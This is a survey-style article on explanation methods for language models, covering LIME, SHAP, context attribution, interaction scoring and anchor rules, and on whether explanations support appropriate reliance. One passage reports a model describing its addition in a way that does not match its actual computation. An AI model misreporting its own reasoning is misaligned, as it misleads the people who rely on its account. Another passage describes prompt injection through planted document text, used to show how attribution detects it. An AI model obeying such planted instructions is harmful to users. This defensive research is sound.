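# Explanation methods for language models, and whether they make model behaviour match human expectations

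## What explanations of language models are, and what they are meant to achieve

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people understandable reasons for what a machine-learning model does. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, these reasons can be a score for each word of the input, a rule, a small edit to the input that would have changed the answer, or an account that the model writes itself. Researchers, companies and regulators hope that explanations will help people know what to expect of a model and notice when it goes wrong. Experiments can test whether they do, but the answer depends a good deal on what "expect" means.

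### Why the outputs need explaining

A language model predicts the next word of a text. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations on numbers that stand for words. Its behaviour depends on other numbers, called parameters. A large model has billions or even trillions of parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand. *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes how developers start with random values and have the model guess the next word in one snippet of text after another. After each of trillions of guesses, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely.

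Developers can read every parameter of a trained model and record what each component does in response to a prompt, the text a user types in, but they cannot use these numbers to predict how the model will respond to the next prompt. Researchers have also found that a model may follow different procedures for variations of a single task, and that when they switch off one part, other parts sometimes take over its function. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, states that developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do. Anthropic's researchers could trace some of the computation directly, but this took them a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, and they recovered only a fraction of what the model had computed.

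The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives four reasons for wanting explanations: ethics, safety, accountability after something has gone wrong, and scientific understanding. It defines safety as making sure that a model performs within expectations in deployment. This definition leaves open whose expectations these are and what they are about.

### Kinds of explanation

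Most of the methods are *post-hoc*, meaning that they explain an already trained model without altering it. *Intrinsic* methods instead rely on a model whose design makes it readable, such as a small decision tree. Post-hoc methods cannot harm the model's performance, and an investigator can apply them after an accident, even to a model that was not designed to be explained. However, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) says that they rest on approximations of the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" as one that also needs verifying. Their example is attention, a component that weights the words of a text against one another, which some researchers took for a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on it.

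*From Features to Actions* (2026) defines a method as *model-agnostic* if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. A model-specific method also uses the model's internals. Model-agnostic methods usually work with *perturbations*, which are changed copies of an input. For example, a method might delete a word, run the model again and compare the new output with the original. In principle, anyone who can send text to a model can do this.

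A *local* explanation concerns one output, while a *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. Madsen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Their example model gives the correct label, negative, a probability of only 0.18 for the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". A global explanation might describe which linguistic information the classifier uses across all reviews. The following invented examples show what local explanations of this mistake could look like.

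| Kind | What it gives | For the misread review |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A number for each part of the input, for how much it contributed to the output | "handsome" +0.6, "suspense" +0.2, "unfulfilling" −0.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that, when it holds, almost always keeps the output the same whatever else changes | If the review contains "handsome", the label stays positive |
| Counterfactual explanation | A small change to the input that would have changed the output | Replace "handsome" with "drab" and the label becomes negative |
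| Self-explanation | The model's own account in words, written before or after the answer | "The reviewer admires the film's looks and its suspense." |

An anchor's *precision* is how often the output stays the same when the rule holds, and its *coverage* is how often the rule holds. A *human rationale* is a person's explanation for the correct answer, given as either part of the input or a reason in words. In this example, it would presumably be "unfulfilling".

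Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, put the idea of a local explanation into a formula. Let *f* be the model, *x* the input, and *N* a neighbourhood of inputs similar to *x*. The explanation is a simpler function *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*; *N*) + λ · Ω(*g*)

where L measures how far *g* departs from *f* on inputs in *N*, Ω(*g*) measures how complicated *g* is, and λ, which is zero or more, sets how heavily complexity counts. Raising λ buys a simpler explanation and pays for it in accuracy. The formula suits word scores and rules better than it suits prose, although Atakishiyev and colleagues count prose explanations as local too. Nobody can run a paragraph on neighbouring inputs, unless a reader does so in their head.

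Surveys classify explanation methods in different ways. Madsen and colleagues arrange them by how abstractly they communicate, from highlighted words to sentences and general rules, and by how much access to the model they need. They expect more abstract explanations to be easier to understand but to reflect the model less accurately. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, classify methods by model architecture: encoder-only models such as BERT, which analyse text; decoder-only models such as GPT-4, which generate text word by word; and encoder-decoder models, which combine the two. Of the 24 methods in their overview, 20 are post-hoc and 16 explain only single outputs. An earlier version by Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025) also recorded the access each method needs, and marked ten as working from outside the model. Atakishiyev and colleagues mainly distinguish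 local explanation from *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) groups explanations by whether they look for the cause in the features of the input, the knowledge inside the model, or the training samples.

None of these schemes sorts methods by whether they work. Many of the best-known methods were developed for classifiers, which pick one label from a short list, whereas a chatbot writes paragraphs.

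### A convincing explanation that is false

When asked for the sum of 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, answers 95. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the model's internal computation and found a different procedure. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. Anthropic's researchers guess that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way to do it.

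The carrying story is *plausible*, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as convincing to people, but not very *faithful*, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect what determined the output. Readers can't tell how faithful an explanation is just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility even when they are labelled as something else. They also doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no.

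*Simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's outputs on unseen inputs. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses it to measure faithfulness, assuming that a faithful explanation should let someone reproduce the model's decisions. But an unfaithful explanation can also help an observer predict outputs, as in the addition example. A reader who believes the model carried the 1 will predict most of its answers correctly, because carrying the 1 and the model's actual procedure usually give the same total. The false explanation would mislead the reader only on sums where the two procedures give different answers.

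An explanation that is plausible but not faithful can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) think self-explanations are especially likely to mislead in this way, because developers optimise language models to produce coherent and helpful text. They cite experiments in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. They also note that plausibility depends on the reader, since technical vocabulary that impresses a patient may strike a doctor as nonsense.

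### Trust and reliance

Papers on explainable AI often name trust as the goal. *Trust* is an attitude towards a system, while *reliance* is the act of using its output. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) argued that trust guides reliance when a machine's complexity makes a complete understanding impractical. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that trust is also coarser than reliance, because trust is a broad impression, while people accept or reject advice case by case.

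Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because they found it socially easier to approach. This is qualitative evidence from one setting, but *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, also found several studies in which what people reported did not match what they did. Researchers measure self-reports most often.

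Suppose an assistant answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. A user who trusts it completely accepts 20 wrong answers, and a user who distrusts it completely rejects 80 right ones. An explanation that only moves users from one attitude to the other does not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Reliance is *appropriate* when people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that researchers now prefer this aim to maximum trust. Reducing trust is not a remedy in itself, since it may lead people to avoid the system.

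An explanation could be untrue and still help users decide when to rely on a model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it because the highlights look sensible only when the answer is correct, even though they do not show how the model decides. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This example does not quite refute them, because its users are safe only as long as sensible-looking highlights happen to accompany correct answers.

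*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust separately from trustworthiness. Both definitions involve a person H, a model M and a *contract* C, which is some specified behaviour that H counts on, such as correct answers or equal treatment of people of different races. M is *trustworthy* with respect to C if it is capable of keeping to C. H *trusts* M with respect to C if H believes M is trustworthy in this sense and accepts vulnerability to what M does, so trust requires that H has something to lose.

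Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse (or replacing it with one that is always right), and measuring trust again. If trust doesn't change, something else caused it, perhaps a polished interface. By this definition, a person can have unwarranted trust even in an excellent model, though they then avoid harm only by luck.

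Jacovi, Miller and colleagues hold that an explanation can also succeed by lowering trust, if the model deserves distrust. Much existing research fits poorly with their requirement that trust involve risk. Of the seven datasets they examined in ERASER, a collection for testing explanations in language processing, they found only two or three where a person would both depend on the model's help and could lose something by doing so. In their view, asking participants whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

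### Three things "as expected" can mean

A model may match human expectations because people can predict its behaviour, because it reaches its outputs for reasons they think right, or because it acts on values they hold. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues account for all three. They treat anticipating the model's behaviour as the goal of trust. Trust is *intrinsic*, in their terms, when a user understands the model's real reasoning and finds that it agrees with their own idea of good reasoning. Values can be included as terms of a contract.

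An explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour without achieving its other aims. The same paper describes a model, such as a credit-scoring system, that is right half the time, which is no better than chance. An explanation shows that the model is right more often for some sub-populations than for others. A loan officer who learns this can better judge when to trust the score, but the model remains as inaccurate and unequal as before.

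A model can have good reasons for its outputs and still be unpredictable to its users or serve bad ends. A diagnostic model might weigh exactly the findings that specialists weigh, but a patient who does not know what those findings are could not predict its diagnoses. Being able to read the model's reasoning would not help much, because a layperson with no prior view of sound medical reasoning has nothing to compare it with. A model that writes fraudulent emails may also reason impeccably about what the victim will believe.

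Anthropic's research describes a case that comes close to matching human values without meeting people's other expectations. Most people would want a model to decline a question when it lacks the facts, and Claude did so when researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a name it had no information on. Claude refused by default rather than by reviewing the evidence, and an internal signal for familiar names switched that default off. The refusal was honest, but the mechanism used familiarity with a name as a crude substitute for knowledge about the person, and an outsider could hardly guess which names would count as familiar. When the model recognised a name but knew nothing else about the person, the same mechanism could lead it to invent an answer, and its behaviour would no longer match human values.

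### Two routes from explanation to agreement

A post-hoc explanation does not change the model. It can therefore narrow the gap between the model's behaviour and a person's expectations only by bringing those expectations closer to what the model does, or by giving someone grounds to change the model.

Correcting the person can close the gap completely if the expectation was a prediction, but not if it concerned the model's reasons or values. A loan officer who discovers that a model treats one group unfairly has a more accurate belief, but the model is still just as unfair, and the most the officer can do alone is stop using it. To bring the model's reasons or values into line, a developer has to act on the explanation, and the repair may fail. Hase and colleagues (2023), in a study reviewed by Atakishiyev and colleagues, used a tracing method to locate where a model stores a fact, and found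 that the location had essentially no bearing on whether an edit to that fact succeeded.

Four kinds of work provide evidence on whether explanations correct people's expectations of a model. Proofs establish what a given type of explanation can or cannot guarantee about a model. Automated tests check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, often by changing the input and running the model again. Proofs and tests help determine whether an explanation contains anything true for a reader to learn, but they cannot show that anyone learned it. To test that, researchers run experiments in which people predict a model's outputs or decide whether to accept them. Pooled analyses combine the results of many such experiments.

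Training experiments give the most direct evidence on whether explanations can help change a model. In these experiments, developers train a model using explanations, human rationales or statements of values, then compare its behaviour with that of a model trained without them. Experiments in which people use explanations to find a fault or choose the better of two models are also relevant, because developers need to know what is wrong with a model before they can repair it.

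Researchers could get evidence about both routes by testing explanations in the setting where people will use them and measuring outcomes such as patients' survival or students' grades. Madsen and colleagues report that researchers in language processing rarely run such tests, because they are slow and specific to one application. Even simpler experiments take time, and researchers often shorten them by replacing the human reader with a simulated user. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, for instance, uses a language model to make the predictions. Madsen and colleagues warn that this substitution gives over-optimistic results.

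## Scoring the words of an input: LIME, SHAP and their versions for generated text

LIME and SHAP are the two most widely adopted attribution methods, according to Zia and Malik's *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026). Both can score words without using the model's internals, by running the model on many copies of the input with different words hidden. They differ in how they turn the model's outputs into scores.

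### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Suppose a classifier has labelled a film review positive. LIME represents the review as a row of ones, one for each distinct word, and makes altered copies by randomly changing some ones to zeros, which deletes those words. Some copies lose a word or two and others lose almost every word. LIME then runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of the label "positive".

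A copy that has kept most of its words is better evidence about this particular review than one that has lost nearly all of them. LIME therefore weights each copy *z* by its closeness to the original *x*:

π(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here D is a measure of distance (cosine distance, in the case of text) and σ sets how fast the weight falls as the copies become less similar. The last step is to fit a linear model *g*, which has a fixed number for each word and adds up the numbers of the words that are present. LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

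Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's probability for the copy. The sum grows when *g* predicts the classifier badly, especially on close copies. Ω keeps the explanation short: it is zero if *g* uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. Trying every possible set of K words would take too long, so LIME chooses them with lasso, a type of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero, and then refits the weights of the chosen words. Those weights are the scores that the user sees.

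Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, but LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy alone did not reveal this problem. Developers who learn of it from the explanation can clean the data and train a better classifier.

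LIME has two weaknesses. First, if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the original text, no linear model will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the perturbed copies and showing it to the user. Second, the copies are random, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME, and Zia and Malik also mention its instability across runs. The problem is not always severe. *From Features to Actions* reports stable rankings from attribution methods on a classification task, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

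### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP borrows its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Imagine that the players join the game one at a time in a random order, and that each gets credit for the change in the payoff at the moment of joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

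φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

For a text, the players are its M words. The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word *i*, and *v*(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the M words in which exactly the words in S come before word *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP, for Shapley Additive Explanations. Their scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's actual output and a base value, which is the average output when no word is known. They call this property *local accuracy*. They also require that a missing word gets a score of zero, and that a word's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before,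 whichever other words are present. Using older results from game theory, they proved that only Shapley values meet all three requirements among methods that add up one score per word, so LIME with its usual weights does not. The proof doesn't show whether one score per word is enough to describe what the model does.

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words. That means 32 subsets for a sentence of five words and more than 10³⁰ for a text of a hundred. For inputs of thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) calls it intractable. One way round this is to sample random orders instead of going through them all. Lundberg and Lee's own shortcut, Kernel SHAP, is a linear regression like LIME's with a different weight for each copy:

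π(*z*) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, *k*) · *k* · (M − *k*) ]

where *k* is the number of words that the copy keeps and C(M, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite for the full text and for the empty one, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both ends. Between the ends, copies with very few or nearly all of their words count most. In a sentence of five words, a copy that keeps one word or four weighs three times as much as a copy that keeps two or three. If the regression covers every subset, it returns the exact Shapley values, and if it covers a sample, it returns an estimate. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer runs of the model than sampling for each word separately.

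Researchers also have to decide how to represent an unknown word, because most models cannot process an input with arbitrary gaps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two common approaches. An *interventional* value function fills the gaps with reference values regardless of the words that remain, while a *conditional* one averages only over inputs that fit those words. The two agree only if the words are independent of one another, which they are not in real sentences. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and ask researchers to report the ones they made.

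### What the scores hide: "This movie is not bad"

Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" positive. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat only "not" and "bad" as players and replace the other words with random substitutes in every copy of the sentence. The payoff is the share of copies that the classifier labels positive. In this invented example, the share is 0.50 with neither word held fixed. It falls to 0.40 with only "not" fixed and to 0.10 with only "bad" fixed, as one might expect of words that often appear in complaints. With both fixed, it rises to 0.97.

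The two words can be added in only two orders. If "not" is added first, the share changes by 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10. If it is added after "bad", the share changes by 0.97 − 0.10 = +0.87. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these changes, 0.385. For "bad", the two changes are −0.40 and +0.57, which average 0.085. The two scores add up to 0.47, the difference between 0.50 and 0.97.

A LIME-style linear fit that weights all four kinds of copy equally has the same slopes, 0.385 and 0.085. But its base is lower, and it predicts 0.73 for the copies with both words, where the model gives 0.97.

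| Words held fixed | Model | Equally weighted linear fit | Base value plus SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.885 |
| "bad" | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.585 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The linear fit is off by about 0.24 in every row. Giving the last row more weight, as LIME would, brings that prediction closer to 0.97 but makes the others worse. SHAP is exact in the first and last rows and off by almost 0.5 in the middle two. No pair of scores, one for each word, can fit every row, because the effect of "not" depends on whether "bad" is present. This dependence is called an *interaction*. The score of 0.385 is the average of a small negative effect and a large positive one, and a reader can't recover either effect from the average alone.

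The score for "bad" is more misleading. It is positive, so a reader who takes it at face value will expect "bad" by itself to push a review towards the positive label, but it lowers the share from 0.50 to 0.10. Most people would have correctly guessed that it lowers the share before they saw the explanation. These are the true Shapley values for this model, so the false expectation does not come from a calculation error. An anchor could avoid the problem by including both words in one rule.

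The plots that show the scores can also be unreadable. Zia and Malik used software to read back 200 words per language from standard LIME and SHAP plots in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, which are written from right to left. The software got between 82% and 98% of the characters wrong because the plotting library drew words backwards or disconnected their letters. The scores next to the words were still valid. A mid-2026 update to the library fixed the default text for Arabic and Persian, but the plots are still laid out from left to right.

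### Choosing a number for a generated answer

LIME and SHAP can score the words of a classifier's input by measuring how the probability it returns changes when words are removed. Because a chatbot returns text rather than a number, anyone who applies these methods to one first has to choose a number to explain.

One option is to hide part of the prompt and compute how likely the model would now be to write its original answer. This requires the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide. The alternative is to let the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer.

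*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores tokens by how similar the model's answers are with and without them. It removes tokens from the prompt, collects the new answers and compares each with the original by the words they share, giving common words less weight. A token's score is the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent. This score generally differs from the Shapley value for prompts of three or more tokens, because the Shapley formula weights subsets by their size and this average does not. Shared words are also a crude measure of meaning, since "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" have almost all their words in common.

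Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP's scores by inserting random words into prompts, assuming that these words should matter little. TokenSHAP scored the real words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. The difference was 0.019 when a language model judged importance and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should show no difference on average, so a gap about half as large as TokenSHAP's suggests that the test was noisy.

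In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared several such numbers using a framework called MExGen. Explanations based on the original answer's probability performed best across different ways of measuring the result, and the researchers recommend using this probability when it is available. The closest substitute was BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare two texts. But when they showed explanations of news summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, significantly more practitioners thought the BERTScore version explained the model better. Like other human ratings, these measure plausibility, and the researchers themselves caution that the survey recorded perceptions.

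### Units and cost

By default, LIME makes thousands of copies of each input. Ribeiro and colleagues could run 5,000 through a small classifier on a laptop in under three seconds. With a large language model, each copy requires a separate call, which takes time and often costs money, and a prompt may contain several documents. Most methods for generated text therefore score units larger than words, make fewer calls, or both.

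MExGen scores sentences first, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. In its version of LIME, the number of model calls is a fixed multiple of the number of units, for example ten calls per unit, and each altered copy of the input changes only a few units. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the framework on three models by removing the top-scoring text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. On one-sentence news summaries by a small model, MExGen's LIME scored 14.7, against 10.7 for the SHAP library's standard method for text. On question answering the scores were closer, at 61.2 and 59.4. The simplest method they tried, removing one unit at a time, scored 14.1 on the summaries and 59.9 on question answering. LIME's more elaborate calculation therefore added little on these summaries, but it accounted for most of the small gain over SHAP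 on question answering. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen to three models with seven to eight billion parameters, scoring sentences first and then words.

When a system looks up documents before it answers, whole documents can be scored instead of words. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Shapley values to estimate how much each document contributes to the probability of each output token. The method calls the model about ten times per document, or fewer when there are few enough documents to try every combination.

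ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), can use fewer model calls than there are sentences to score. It hides random sets of sentences, computes the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a linear model with lasso. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so most of the weights are zero. In one example, 32 calls were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, ContextCite with 32 calls matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. Its scores also predicted fairly well how the answer's probability would change when random sets of sentences were removed. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

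A high ContextCite score means that a sentence led the model to its statement, not that the sentence supports it. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence should score high even though it contradicts the answer. This makes the method useful for catching prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a document. In more than 95% of the attacks that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried, the planted text had the highest score. The scores can show a user who expected an honest summary of a web page that the answer came from the attacker.

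If the model answered only from what it learned in training, no part of the context should score high, but some methods can't detect this case. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts TokenShapley, which computes scores from the model's internal states, by counting a passage as a source if it has at least an average share of the total score. Unless all the scores are zero, at least one passage always meets this threshold, so the rule can't identify answers that came from training alone.

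The newest work on reducing computation estimates the effect of removing each token on its own. Measuring these effects directly takes one model call per token. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates them all together, with a number of calls that depends on the desired accuracy but not on the length of the prompt. The method reduces the attention that the model pays to a token instead of deleting it. Backpropagation gives the effect of a slight reduction for every token in a single pass. Random probes then estimate how these effects change as the reduction approaches full deletion, and the method directly measures the tokens with the most uncertain estimates. Its guarantee holds if the more complicated effects shrink quickly enough, and it needs access to the model's internals. It was tested on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B,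 which is far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots.

Removing one part at a time can give scores that add up to more or less than the whole effect. In the "not bad" example, the share falls by 0.87 without "not" and by 0.57 without "bad", which add up to more than the whole 0.97. The total is too low when text is redundant. If two sentences both contain the answer, deleting either one changes little, so both look unimportant.

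### Scoring combinations of words

SPEX, by Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), scores combinations of words. In their example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words singly credit "never" and "fails" separately for the positive label, while SPEX identifies the pair. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of words. In the "not bad" example, the term for the pair adds 0.2425 to the output when both words are present, which is the amount the linear fit missed.

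A text of *n* words has 2ⁿ such terms, far too many to compute. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few are large, and that these mostly involve fewer than five words. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a method for recovering messages sent over a noisy line, and decodes the important combinations from the model's responses. It can handle inputs of about 1,000 units, whereas earlier methods for scoring combinations were limited to around 20.

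Kang and colleagues measured how well an explanation predicts the model's output on randomly masked copies of the input. They used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% better than methods that give each word one score. SHAP does especially badly by this measure, and its R² can be below zero (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *ProxySPEX*). Across the four rows of the "not bad" table, for example, R² is about 0.40 for the linear fit and −0.20 for SHAP. SHAP has to be exact when both words are present or both are missing, which makes it less accurate when only one is missing. The comparison is a little unfair to SHAP, because its purpose is to divide the credit for one output. The masked copies also lack about half their words on average, so a high R² is weak evidence that an explanation will predict the model's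 response to a new, complete sentence.

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, a harmless version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. SHAP attributed the error to the word "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley" acted in combination with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the famous puzzle rather than the changed one. Knowing this makes it easier to predict which other questions the model will get wrong.

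SPEX also recovered the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering questions in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions draw on several articles. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the human annotations are flat lists, so it is doubtful that they can test combinations, and that researchers have tested SPEX on only a few datasets. Agreement with people also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since a model may reach the right answer from other sentences.

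The main obstacle is the number of model calls, which for SPEX is about 20,000 for an input of 100 units. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations of the same words usually matter too. ProxySPEX uses this pattern to reach the same accuracy with about a tenth of the calls. It was 15 to 25% more faithful than a linear fit, averaged over four datasets. Users still have to interpret the result, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through combinations by hand can be slow.

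| Method | Number explained | Units | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | Similarity of new answers to the original | Tokens or longer strings | At least one per token |
| MExGen | Probability of the original answer, or similarity | Sentences, then phrases or words | Proportional to the number of units |
| ContextCite | Probability of the original answer or of one statement | Mainly sentences | 32 to 256 in tests |
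| SPEX | Score of a label, or probability of the original answer | Words, sentences or documents | About 20,000 for 100 units |
| ProxySPEX | As for SPEX | Words or sentences | About a tenth of SPEX |
| Method of Liaw and colleagues | Any score computed from the model, such as the probability of the answer | Tokens | Independent of length |

### Agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a database, reading the result and then making a booking. Its final message often depends on its earlier messages, and attribution methods tend to trace it back only as far as those.

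*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to the step just before, a confirmation that the booking has been cancelled, which does not mention insurance. The claim actually comes from the customer's health reason and an insurance entry in a database, which the agent had combined several steps earlier. Tokengeist finds such sources by repeating the attribution, first on the statement, then on the earlier steps it depends on, and so on until it reaches something the agent did not write.

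Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. A single round of attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, and repeated attribution found 82% to 94%. Language models produced the reference answers, although the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 and people settled the 1.1% of cases where the models disagreed most. Some of the conversations came from GPT-4.1, whose internals are not public, so a different model did the attribution. In those cases, Tokengeist shows where the information appears in the transcript, which is not necessarily what caused GPT-4.1 to write its answer.

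Even a correct chain of sources does not show which step was a mistake. *From Features to Actions* compared attribution with checks on the agent's log, using two collections of agent tasks. SHAP and LIME could show which kinds of behaviour, such as choosing the right tool, were associated with success over many runs, but they could not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular run. The checks could. In these, a language model read each log without knowing whether the task had succeeded and marked which rules of good conduct the agent had broken. Losing track of the current state of the task was 2.7 times more prevalent in failed runs and was associated with a 49% lower probability of success. *SkillShapley* (2026) also uses attribution, but divides the credit among the steps of an agent's skill instead of the words of a prompt.

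## Anchor rules: conditions that hold an output in place

Attribution scores explain one text and do not show which other texts the explanation applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) treats this as a weakness of LIME, which the same researchers had invented. It gives an example in which LIME shows "not" pushing a review towards a positive label, although the word has no such effect in another review. A reader who applied the first explanation to the second review would be wrong. The paper instead proposes rules called anchors, which apply only to texts that contain all of their words, so the reader can tell when a rule does not apply.

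### What counts as an anchor

Let *f* be the model and *x* the input. A rule A is a set of conditions that are all true of *x*, for example that the text contains "not" and that it contains "bad". To test A, the method draws perturbed copies *z* of the input that still satisfy the rule, and counts how many keep the original output. The precision of the rule is the expected share:

prec(A) = P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) ), with *z* drawn from D(*z* | A)

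D is the *perturbation distribution*, the recipe for making random copies, and D(*z* | A) is the same recipe limited to copies that satisfy A. The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, a threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Since nobody can run a model on every possible copy, they ask for statistical confidence instead of certainty:

P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

With τ = 0.95, up to 5% of the copies that satisfy the rule may get a different label. With δ = 0.05, there is also up to a 5% chance that the sample was misleading and the true precision is below 0.95.

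A rule that lists every word of the text always passes this test, but it applies to hardly anything else. Among the rules that pass, the method therefore looks for the one with the greatest coverage:

cov(A) = P( A holds for *z* ), with *z* drawn from D(*z*)

In an earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters*, the same team (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) looked for the shortest precise rule instead. They reasoned that short rules take less effort to read and usually cover more.

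### How the search works

A text of 20 different words has more than a million possible rules. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that, for a common class of neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient set of features, or even approximating its size, is computationally intractable. A practical method therefore has to settle for a good rule that may not be the smallest.

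The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition per round. Each round looks for the most precise candidates, and every check requires running the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. A pull means making one copy that satisfies the rule and running the model on it. The pull scores 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if it changes.

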